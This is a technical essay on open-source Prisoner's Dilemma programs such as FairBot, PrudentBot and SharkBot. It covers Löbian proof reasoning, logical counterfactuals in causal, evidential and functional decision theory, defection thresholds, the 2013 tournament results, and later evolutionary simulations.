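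This removes the spurious conditional in the choice between $1 and $10. PA proves from the rules of the game that choosing *b* pays $10. If PA also proved that choosing *b* pays $0, it would prove that you don't choose *b*, and step 1 rules out such a proof. Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses spurious counterfactuals in this setting, where an agent knows its whole environment and searches for a provable payoff for each action.

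The program also handles CooperateBot correctly. PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 3", so the program defects. When the program plays a copy of itself, PA proves that both make the same move, so each gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and both cooperate.

Step 1 keeps you from misleading yourself by making your own move unprovable in PA, but this also makes cooperation with FairBot impossible, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that you cooperate. Such a proof would also show that you don't defect, and step 1 would then make you defect. So if PA is sound, the proof doesn't exist, FairBot defects, and you get at most 1.

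You can run into the same difficulty without adding step 1 explicitly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version of UDT that starts with the best outcome and makes the first move it can prove leads there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first looks for a way to get 3. Suppose PA proved that this program cooperates with FairBot. Then "if I defect, I get 3" would also be provable, because "I defect" would be provably false. The program would find that proof and defect, contradicting the proof that it cooperates.

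### SharkBot

FairBot chooses without seeing your move, so it responds to what PA can prove about that move. This matters with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that you defect. With no limit on proof length, CupodBot proves that DefectBot defects, so it defects too. FairBot also defects against CupodBot, but only because its search for a proof that CupodBot cooperates fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails. CupodBot therefore cooperates, and FairBot gets 3. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the versions with length limits have the same outcome, but had no proof.

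"If I defected" may be meant literally, or it may mean "if the opponent could prove that I defect". A reader who found the choice of DefectBot arbitrary proposed SharkBot, a program that uses the second meaning. SharkBot checks whether the opponent would cooperate with SharkBot itself, rather than with DefectBot, even if SharkBot's defection were provable. If so, the opponent is safe to exploit.

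Taken informally, the question gives the right answer for all three of the opponents that matter most here:

- CooperateBot would still cooperate, so you should defect.
- FairBot would defect, because a consistent theory that proves you defect can't also prove that you cooperate. You should cooperate.
- ExceptionBot would act as FairBot, so you should cooperate with it too.

Supposing there is a proof that you defect is different from the DefectBot test, though another participant in the discussion worried that the two might be the same. ExceptionBot is a counterexample because its special rule depends on your code, and the supposition adds a fact about your move in this match without changing your code.

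The proposal combines Payor's version of FairBot with a second condition. SharkBot cooperates if and only if both of these hold:

1. PA proves "if PA proves that SharkBot cooperates, the opponent cooperates".
2. PA does not prove "PA proves that SharkBot defects, and the opponent cooperates anyway".

SharkBot's proposer conjectured, with fair confidence, that it would cooperate with FairBot and with its own copies, defect against CooperateBot, and exploit more weak opponents than PrudentBot does. Others in the discussion doubted this because SharkBot's second condition requires a search to fail, and PA can't prove that any of its own searches fail.

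Working through the matches without limits on proof length confirms the doubt. SharkBot defects against CooperateBot. Condition 1 holds trivially, and condition 2 fails if PA proves that PA proves that SharkBot defects. So if PA proves that SharkBot defects, SharkBot defects. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that SharkBot defects, so it does and scores 3.

Against FairBot the result is worse than anyone in the discussion suggested:

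1. FairBot's definition guarantees condition 1.
2. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that SharkBot cooperates. The statement in condition 2 would therefore mean that PA proves both that SharkBot defects and that it cooperates, so that PA is inconsistent.
3. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove its own inconsistency. Condition 2 holds, and SharkBot cooperates.
4. FairBot needs a proof in PA that SharkBot cooperates. PA would have to prove that the search in condition 2 fails, and it can't. FairBot defects.

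SharkBot gets 0, so FairBot exploits it, even though FairBot was not designed to exploit anyone. Payor's program is safe because, whenever it cooperates, PA can prove that it does, but the second condition removes that guarantee.

Two SharkBots defect against each other. By Löb's theorem, condition 1 now requires a proof that SharkBot cooperates, and that proof would again have to show that a search in PA fails.

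### Two attempts to repair SharkBot

PrudentBot deals with failed searches by asking for a positive proof in a stronger theory. You can treat SharkBot in the same way by replacing condition 2 with this one:

2. PA+1 proves "if PA proves that SharkBot defects, the opponent defects".

FairBot now passes. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that PA doesn't prove both moves, and PA can verify that this proof exists. The rest of the argument is the same as for PrudentBot and FairBot, so both cooperate.

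But the new SharkBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Since CooperateBot never defects, condition 2 now requires PA+1 to prove that PA has no proof of SharkBot's defection. Suppose PA proves that SharkBot cooperates. PA+1 can verify this and, since it proves that PA is consistent, conclude that PA doesn't prove that SharkBot defects. So condition 2 holds and SharkBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that SharkBot cooperates. "If PA proves that SharkBot defects, CooperateBot defects" is another spurious counterfactual, because it is provable only because PA doesn't prove that SharkBot defects.

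A participant in the discussion suggested a variant that uses PA for both conditions, but hadn't checked it. This variant defects against CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copies, because PA can't prove that anything is unprovable.

The table gives each rule's payoffs without length limits. A program that plays chicken defects if it finds no payoff for one of its moves.

| Rule | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | ExceptionBot | Its own copy |
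|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching rule or CIMCIC** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Playing chicken** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **SharkBot as proposed** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **SharkBot, condition 2 proved in PA** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SharkBot, condition 2 proved in PA+1** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only PrudentBot gets both 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from FairBot. A cleverer condition wouldn't let the other rules do the same, because by Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, a modal agent that involves no third program can't provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. The theorem covers the rules in the first five rows even though they mention the program's own move, because a standard theorem of provability logic lets you eliminate such references, as happened when the matching rule reduced to FairBot's. SharkBot was meant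 to improve on PrudentBot by removing DefectBot, but DefectBot was the third program that made PrudentBot work.

The theorem doesn't cover programs with limits on proof length. One participant suggested that carefully chosen limits might let SharkBot work as its proposer intended, but nobody in the discussion constructed such a program.

### What three decision theories mean by "if I defected"

Philosophers have their own accounts of what to suppose when you consider a move. The three best-known theories disagree about FairBot.

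In causal decision theory, you evaluate defection by imagining your move set to "defect" and changing only what the move itself causes. The opponent chose its move based on your code, without seeing your move, so its move stays the same. The dominance argument therefore applies again, and you defect against every opponent, getting 3 against CooperateBot but only 1 against FairBot.

The answer changes if the program's author is the one choosing. Submitting different code causes FairBot to act differently, so under causal decision theory the author should submit a program that cooperates with FairBot. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same split for an agent that is about to be copied and meet its copy. Under the theory, the agent should change itself into one that cooperates before the copying but not afterwards, because changing one copy then no longer affects the other.

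Evidential decision theory treats your move as evidence about the opponent's. You suppose you have learned that you defect, and ask how likely the opponent is to cooperate given that information. This gives the right answers for both CooperateBot, which is still certain to cooperate, and FairBot, which is now certain to defect because it is unexploitable.

If you know your own code well enough to be certain that you will cooperate, defecting has probability zero, and the probability of your opponent's response given that you defect is undefined. Leaving a little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would choose the best action only if cosmic rays hit it, so it treats choosing that action as evidence that it has been damaged.

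The same thing can happen against FairBot. Suppose your code cooperates, FairBot has proved this, and you could defect only through a hardware fault. FairBot's proof relies only on your code, so it doesn't account for the fault. So if you do defect, FairBot has almost certainly cooperated, and defecting seems to yield 3. But if you act on that reasoning, your code doesn't cooperate, and FairBot would never have found its proof.

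In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed from the same line of work as UDT, you suppose that your decision procedure has a different output. Everything that depends on that output changes with it, including an identical copy's move and the result of FairBot's search. CooperateBot's move stays the same because it doesn't depend on your output. The theory therefore recommends defecting against CooperateBot and cooperating with FairBot and ExceptionBot.

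That is the rule this section began with, but it doesn't specify which facts depend on your output. Soares and Fallenstein consider a diagram whose arrows mark logical as well as causal dependence. To draw it, you would have to recognise your own algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another language or disguised it. You would also need an arrow for an opponent that does what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They knew of no general method for finding these connections.

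### Logical counterfactuals in 2026

Your program is deterministic, so only one of your two moves is possible given your code. Supposing that you make the other move means supposing that a calculation has a result it doesn't have. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a counterpossible, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would specify which counterpossibles about programs are true.

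Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory existed, and they doubted whether the question was even clear. Their example is a program that always outputs "Low", although "Med" would pay more and "High" would pay the most. PA proves that the program outputs neither "Med" nor "High", so it also proves every conditional that starts by assuming the program outputs one of them. Their version of UDT may then pick "Med" as the program's best option. They ask whether such a program has options at all, or whether it is more like a rock with "Low" written on it. DefectBot raises the same question, since it isn't obvious what it would mean for DefectBot to cooperate.

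*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) addresses part of the problem by studying counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. It starts from two sentences about the philosopher Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. The standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis make both true because squaring the circle is impossible. They would also make "if I defected, CooperateBot would defect" true for any program that can't defect, which repeats the matching rule's mistake.

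Huang and Wen avoid this with three layers of imagined worlds. The first contains worlds that are really possible. The second contains worlds that break deep facts about nature but obey classical logic, such as one in which gold has atomic number 50. In the third, logic itself can fail. A function selects the worlds relevant to each supposition, and the conditional is true if its second half holds in all of them. If the supposition is logically possible, the function must select worlds that obey logic, so you can still reason normally about what follows. An extended version also requires the function to select at least one world, so that no conditional is true merely because no worlds were selected.

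Huang and Wen prove that both systems are sound and complete, and that a mechanical procedure can decide which formulas are valid. Their formal language contains no arithmetic, so they don't say where a program with the wrong output belongs. The second layer seems the natural place, because you would want to keep reasoning about FairBot by ordinary logic. But you choose the selection function when you set up the model. It could select worlds where FairBot's search fails when you defect, or worlds where FairBot cooperates regardless. The logic permits either choice, so you have to decide how FairBot's move depends on yours before you can use the logic to reason about defecting.

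*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes structural equation models as a common foundation for causal and evidential decision theory. Statisticians use these models to express each quantity as a function of the quantities that determine it. The paper calls counterfactuals notoriously hard to interpret and criticizes decision theorists for using causal diagrams as informal aids without a precise meaning. A structural equation model would give "if I defected" a definite meaning, because you could change one equation and recalculate the rest. For a match between programs, though, someone would first have to write the equation for the opponent's move. CooperateBot's equation would be a constant and FairBot's would depend on what PA can prove about you, so whoever wrote the equation would already need to know whether the opponent was responsive.

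## Choosing a move when the opponent's response stays uncertain

You often can't tell whether an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot would also cooperate with you if you defected, even after reading the rest of its code. You have to move anyway, so you estimate the probability that it would and compare the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

### The threshold for defecting

Let *p* be the probability that the opponent cooperates with you whatever you do, and assume that otherwise it matches your move. If you cooperate, you get 2 in both cases. If you defect, you get 3 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 1 + 2*p*, so defecting is better when *p* is greater than ½.

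The threshold depends on the payoffs. Write *T* for what you get by exploiting the opponent, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection. Defecting is better when *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P* is greater than *R*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*).

The table applies this to three sets of payoffs. The last number in each set is what you get if you cooperate and the opponent defects.

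| Payoffs | Gain if the opponent is unconditional | Loss if it is responsive | Defect when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3, 2, 1, 0** | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **3, 2, 0, −1** | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| **11, 10, 1, 0** | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |

In the last game, you risk 9 points to gain 1 by defecting, so you need odds better than 9 to 1 that your defection will go unanswered. PrudentBot doesn't use the payoffs. It defects against every opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, as if *p* were always above the threshold.

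An unfinished entry for the 2013 tournament would have used a similar rule. The program would have estimated the probability that it could affect the opponent's move and cooperated if that probability was at least ½, a threshold its author derived from the contest's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The author later decided that the program should estimate how much it could change the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

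Let *a* be the probability that the opponent cooperates if you cooperate, and *b* the probability that it cooperates if you defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*a* and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2*b*, so you should cooperate only if *a* − *b* is greater than ½. With payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0, a difference of more than 1/10 is enough. If the opponent moves at random, regardless of what you do, *a* equals *b*, so you should defect however often it cooperates.

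### What the calculation assumes

The probability *p* depends on the result of the DefectBot test. Suppose you draw your opponent at random from 75 FairBots, 20 CooperateBots and 5 ExceptionBots. FairBots defect against DefectBot, so if your opponent cooperates with it, your opponent must be one of the other 25, and *p* is 20/25, or 4/5. Defecting is then worth 2.6 on average and cooperating 2. If the payoffs are instead 11, 10, 1 and 0, defecting is worth 9 on average and cooperating 10, so you should cooperate with the same opponent.

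The simple threshold also assumes that every conditional opponent will return your cooperation, but some won't. A reader defined one such opponent, UnfairBot, in the comments on LaVictoire's post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues. It cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you defect against it, so it cooperates with DefectBot, but you get 0 if you cooperate with it. You need the version with *a* and *b* for such opponents.

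The same reader proved that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it:

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. Every proof search would succeed, and a modal agent would make the same move against all opponents. PA can prove this.
2. For FairBot to cooperate, PA must prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot. For UnfairBot to cooperate, PA must prove that the agent defects against UnfairBot.
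3. If PA proved both, it would prove that the agent makes different moves against the two, and therefore that PA is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out.

A modal agent that gets 2 from FairBot therefore has to give up the 3 that DefectBot gets from UnfairBot.

This approach also assumes that a responsive opponent can work out what you will do. If your program cooperates because of an estimate that the opponent can't reproduce, an opponent like FairBot finds no proof that you cooperate, so it defects. The estimate has to be a fixed part of your code and simple enough for the opponent to reproduce.

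Finally, the calculation assumes that you want as many points as possible. The 2013 tournament offered half a bitcoin to only the top scorer, and some readers complained that this turned the game into a winner-take-all contest. An entrant who only wants to finish first has reasons to keep rivals' scores low and to take risks, and expected points don't account for those reasons.

### When a search runs out of time

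A program with limited time may fail to show that the opponent cooperates with it. Or it may show this but fail to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. The program should have a different default move for each case.

If you can't show that the opponent cooperates with you, defecting is the safe choice, because cooperating could get you 0. One commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested cooperating with very long programs when the search fails, reasoning that a complicated program probably does something more interesting than defect. Another replied that anyone could exploit this by padding a DefectBot with obscure code.

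LaVictoire agreed with the reply. He pointed out that for every modal agent there is a pair of opponents, WaitDefectBot and WaitFairBot, that the agent cannot tell apart, although it should defect against WaitDefectBot and cooperate with WaitFairBot. Cooperating whenever you can't determine an opponent's move would encourage others to make their moves undecidable and then defect.

A critic objected that this amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you. LaVictoire answered that it depends on how the smarter program uses its abilities. The revised FairBot he built for Masquerade can search much stronger theories than PrudentBot does, but it acts as soon as it finds a proof in a weak one. PrudentBot can therefore work out what FairBot will do, and cooperates with it. In his view, you defect only against opponents that keep you from working out how they will treat you.

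Suppose you know that the opponent cooperates with you but can't find out whether it is responsive. You could defect unless you can show that it is responsive, or cooperate unless you can show that it cooperates unconditionally.

Defecting by default is risky for weak reasoners. A participant in the discussion of SharkBot observed that the less capable a program is, the more often it will wrongly conclude that it can get away with defecting. It will make this mistake most often against opponents whose reasoning it can't follow, which are also the ones most likely to have anticipated its defection. The participant said that a program that wants to exploit rocks, meaning opponents whose moves don't depend on its own, had better make sure it is playing against one.

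Cooperating by default forgoes some gains. SlowCooperateBot always cooperates but hides this behind a pointless search, so you would cooperate too and both players would get 2. Each time this happens, you lose only the one extra point you would have gained by defecting. You can use the threshold to decide which mistake to risk. If *p* is still 4/5 after your search has failed, you should defect in the ordinary game and cooperate when the payoffs are 11, 10, 1 and 0.

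The threshold leaves out one disadvantage of cooperating by default. If you cooperate because a search failed, an opponent like FairBot has to prove that the search failed before it can cooperate with you. PA can't prove that an unlimited search in PA failed, which is why SharkBot gets 0 against FairBot. Separately checking that the opponent cooperates with you would raise that payoff to 1, but it wouldn't restore mutual cooperation.

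Limiting proof length doesn't remove the difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving a search has failed can take a longer proof than the search allowed. AntiBot looks for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that AntiBot itself defects. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

1. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and the proof would have established something false. A sound theory contains no such proof.
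2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. If every failed search of this length had a proof of its consequences within *k* symbols, there would be a proof of that length that AntiBot defects. Step 1 rules this out.

Defecting by default can prevent mutual cooperation when proof search is limited. Duclaux and colleagues found that if the proofs PrudentBot needs are too long to find, it ends up in mutual defection with DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copy. It would cooperate with all three if it found the proofs.

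An opponent could reduce the uncertainty by supplying a proof that it would not go on cooperating with a defector. In the comments on LaVictoire's post, a reader suggested that a program that wants others to cooperate should find a proof about its own behaviour once and put it at the start of its source code. Anyone who meets the program then only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding it.

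### Opponents that judge you by how you treat others

In the cases covered so far, wrongly defecting loses you points only in the current match. But some opponents base their moves against you on how you treat a third program, so exploiting that program can lose you points in your matches against them.

A commenter described the general pattern with two programs called BabyBear and MamaBear. BabyBear can be any program. MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. Several opponents follow this pattern:

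| Opponent | Program it watches |
|---|---|
| **TrollBot** | DefectBot |
| **TitForTatBot** | CooperateBot |
| **JustBot** | FairBot |

TrollBot and JustBot also require a proof in PA that you cooperate with the program they watch.

Suppose BabyBear is CooperateBot. If you defect against it, you get 3, but MamaBear then defects against you, so you get at most 1 from that match. If you cooperate with both, you get 2 from each. Exploiting BabyBear therefore scores higher only if BabyBears are more common than MamaBears. But MamaBear's move doesn't depend on how you treat MamaBear, so you could also cooperate with BabyBear and defect against MamaBear for 3. Compared with that option, exploiting BabyBear scores higher only if BabyBears are more than twice as common as MamaBears. The commenter called the ratio of the two an empirical question.

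TrollBot cooperates with you only if you cooperate with DefectBot, which gets you 0 from DefectBot instead of 1. If you also cooperate with TrollBot, you get 2 from it instead of 1, so cooperating with DefectBot is worthwhile only if you expect to meet more TrollBots than DefectBots.

Another commenter extended the idea to an infinite series of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot. The program at each higher level simulates you playing against the program one level below and copies your move. Level 1 is TitForTatBot.

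PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable, so it defects against level 1. Level 2 copies that defection, and the same pattern repeats at each higher level, so PrudentBot and every level from 1 up defect against each other. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and all the higher levels copy its cooperation.

| Player | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
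|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **A program that defects only at level 0** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The program in the last row scores 3 against CooperateBot and accepts a score of 0 against level 1 to restore cooperation from level 2 on. It outscores FairBot only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as level 1 opponents. It is also exploitable, because it knowingly cooperates with an opponent that defects.

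The commenter who proposed the series agreed that you should defect against CooperateBot, but thought the case for defecting was much less clear at, say, level 630. When you meet that opponent, you may well be inside a simulation that a higher level is running to decide how to treat you.

LaVictoire replied that he was content to defect against the whole series unless he expected the levels above 0 to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought occurred naturally. The same condition follows from the table, where PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot at level 0 and one point less at every other level. PrudentBot therefore does better overall exactly when CooperateBots outnumber all the higher levels combined.

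Whether opponents like TrollBot appear depends on who or what produces the opponents. LaVictoire said that he and his coauthors had looked for a formal reason to disregard such opponents but found none that was satisfactory. Another commenter doubted that one existed. People punish some economic strategies as unfair for reasons that look arbitrary from outside, and an unfamiliar kind of agent might do the same. You could learn how often this happens only by observing.

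### What entrants wrote in 2013

The 2013 tournament gives some idea of what kinds of opponents people write. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once and could run for up to ten seconds per match. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* reports that the three top scorers, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time.

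Three entrants submitted a CooperateBot. One had first simulated many of the strategies people were discussing online. Many of these checked whether the opponent cooperated with CooperateBot, so CooperateBot itself did fairly well in the simulation. Another entrant expected the clever programs to cooperate with a CooperateBot but not with one another, and later admitted that this was wrong.

The three programs played identically but scored 24, 26 and 28, because a single round against random opponents involves a lot of luck. The reader who ran the tournament another hundred times got a different order at the top.

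| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | Random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| **rpglover64** | Random | 38 | 32.03 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Random | 36 | 32.48 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | Analysed its opponent | 34 | 34.37 |
| **selbram** | Simulated its opponent, always defected in practice | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Quinn** | Defected except against the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
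| **The three CooperateBots** | Cooperated | 24 to 28 | About 26 |

Most of the entrants who tested their opponents did it by running the opponent's code on an input of their choice:

- HonoreDB's entry ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if it cooperated both times. Otherwise it copied the opponent's move. Testing twice gives some protection against random programs, which may cooperate in a test by chance.
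- selbram's entry was an attempt to test for responsiveness. It was supposed to defect against programs that didn't meaningfully simulate their opponents, such as CooperateBots and random programs. Its author had expected far more programs that would pass.
- nshepperd's entry began as a variant of PrudentBot, with a DefectBot test. The author removed the test for fear that programs that watch how you treat CooperateBot would then defect. With three CooperateBots in the field, the author later thought this had probably been a mistake, though the entry also crashed whenever it simulated certain programs.

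Several entries that ran their opponents also set a timer and defected if the simulation took too long. Quinn's entry took advantage of the time limit by waiting nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and score nothing.

nshepperd's fear was reasonable. The rules of the contest printed TitForTatBot's strategy as their example of a valid entry, and one entrant announced publicly that his program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. According to another reader, the program he actually submitted did the reverse and defected against them. Quinn's entry had cooperated with the CooperateBots to make a good impression on programs of the kind he had announced.

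It is hard to tell whether making a good impression helped. Quinn's entry gave up 3 points by sparing the CooperateBots, yet in the reruns it averaged about one point more than selbram's, which spared no program. But the nine-second wait and other differences between the two programs could also explain this. BloodyShrimp's entry spared the CooperateBots too. Defecting against them would have gained it three points, enough to put it first in the reruns, provided that no other program had responded to the defection in a way that lowered its score.

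The tournament also allows a very rough estimate of *p*. Apart from random programs, the discussion identifies at least five entries that cooperated with DefectBot: the three CooperateBots, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, and the program that defected against itself. If only the CooperateBots count as unconditional, *p* is 3/5, which is above the threshold for the tournament's payoffs and well below the threshold for payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0. The true figure may be higher, because nobody showed that either of the other two would have returned cooperation the way FairBot does.

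Five programs by hobbyists, some of whom were struggling with an unfamiliar programming language, are weak evidence about opponents in general. They do show that even people trying to write good programs sometimes produce unconditional cooperators, and that some opponents cooperate with DefectBot for odd reasons.

### Selection and drift

If opponents come from a population in which successful programs spread, you may be able to predict which ones will remain. A commenter on LaVictoire's post argued that TrollBots would shrink to a negligible share of almost any population that started out varied.

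FairBot and TrollBot earn the same payoff against CooperateBot, DefectBot and TrollBot, but FairBot earns one point more against FairBot and PrudentBot. TrollBot therefore scores lower than FairBot in any population that includes FairBots.

TitForTatBot is harder for selection to remove. It scores 2 against CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copies, and 1 against DefectBot, exactly as FairBot does. Selection in a population of those four programs wouldn't favor FairBot over TitForTatBot, so you can't count on selection to remove every opponent that bases its move on how you treat others.

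Another commenter thought that populations of FairBots would themselves decay. He called an equilibrium stable if, after one player makes a small change, the other player still has no better strategy and the player who changed does strictly worse. Two exact-copy programs are stable in this sense, because each defects against any altered program. Two FairBots are not:

1. A CooperateBot that appears among FairBots gets 2 from everyone, as they do, so nothing stops CooperateBots from becoming common by chance.
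2. Once there are enough CooperateBots, DefectBots can exploit them and spread.
3. The population ends up consisting of DefectBots.

He thought that PrudentBots would fare no better. In a population without unconditional cooperators, a PrudentBot that drops its DefectBot test becomes a FairBot and scores the same as before. PrudentBots also fail to punish many other exploitable programs, such as JustBot, which scores 2 against them.

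The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow. DefectBots outscore FairBots only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots score 0 against them while FairBots score 1, so CooperateBots decline relative to FairBots. Eventually FairBots outnumber CooperateBots, and DefectBots start to decline relative to FairBots. For the population to end in defection, the FairBots would have to die out by chance first, which can happen in a small population.

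DefectBots aren't stable by his definition either. A FairBot among DefectBots gets 1 from each of them, the same as they get from one another, but two FairBots that meet get 2 each.

PrudentBots slow the decay. When a PrudentBot meets a CooperateBot, the PrudentBot gets 3 and the CooperateBot gets 0, so the arrival of CooperateBots helps PrudentBots spread as long as some survive. The drift can go further only after chance has removed the PrudentBots.

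### How programs that use the DefectBot test fared in 2026

Duclaux and colleagues studied selection among eight programs, three of which check how the opponent treats DefectBot. DBot and EBot defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and OBot defects if it doesn't. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so the threshold for defecting is 2/3.

When each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random, the game's equilibria fall into three groups.

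| Outcome | Programs in use | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 3/2 |
| **Full defection** | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 |

DBot appears in none of them. EBot appears only in the second, where three programs limit one another. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot and OBot cooperate with each other.

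In the simulations, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DBot, EBot and OBot died out in every one. TitForTatBot survived in 985 runs, so opponents that check how you treat CooperateBot were common in this setting.

These results assume that DupocBot can't find the proofs it needs to cooperate with DBot and EBot within its length limit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. DupocBot can invade those 41, but only very slowly.

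The level of cooperation also depends on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one opponent, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of the two, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Adding CIMCIC and one more program brought the share back to 100%, because CIMCIC cooperates much as DupocBot does and DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it.

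The failure of DBot and EBot doesn't show that the DefectBot test itself is harmful, because neither program checks that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot does check this, but it wasn't among the eight programs. The simulations also add no new programs after they start, so they can't settle the argument about drift.

From the published outcomes, we can work out how PrudentBot would score at first if a few copies joined one of the fully cooperative populations, where everyone averages 2. PrudentBot would get 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each TitForTatBot. From each DupocBot it would get 2 if the necessary proofs fit within the length limit, and 0 otherwise.

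If the proofs fit, PrudentBot does better than the others when CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots. If they don't, it does better only when CooperateBots make up more than 2/3 of the population, the same threshold as for a single opponent with these payoffs. No fully cooperative equilibrium contains that many CooperateBots, because DefectBot could then invade as well.
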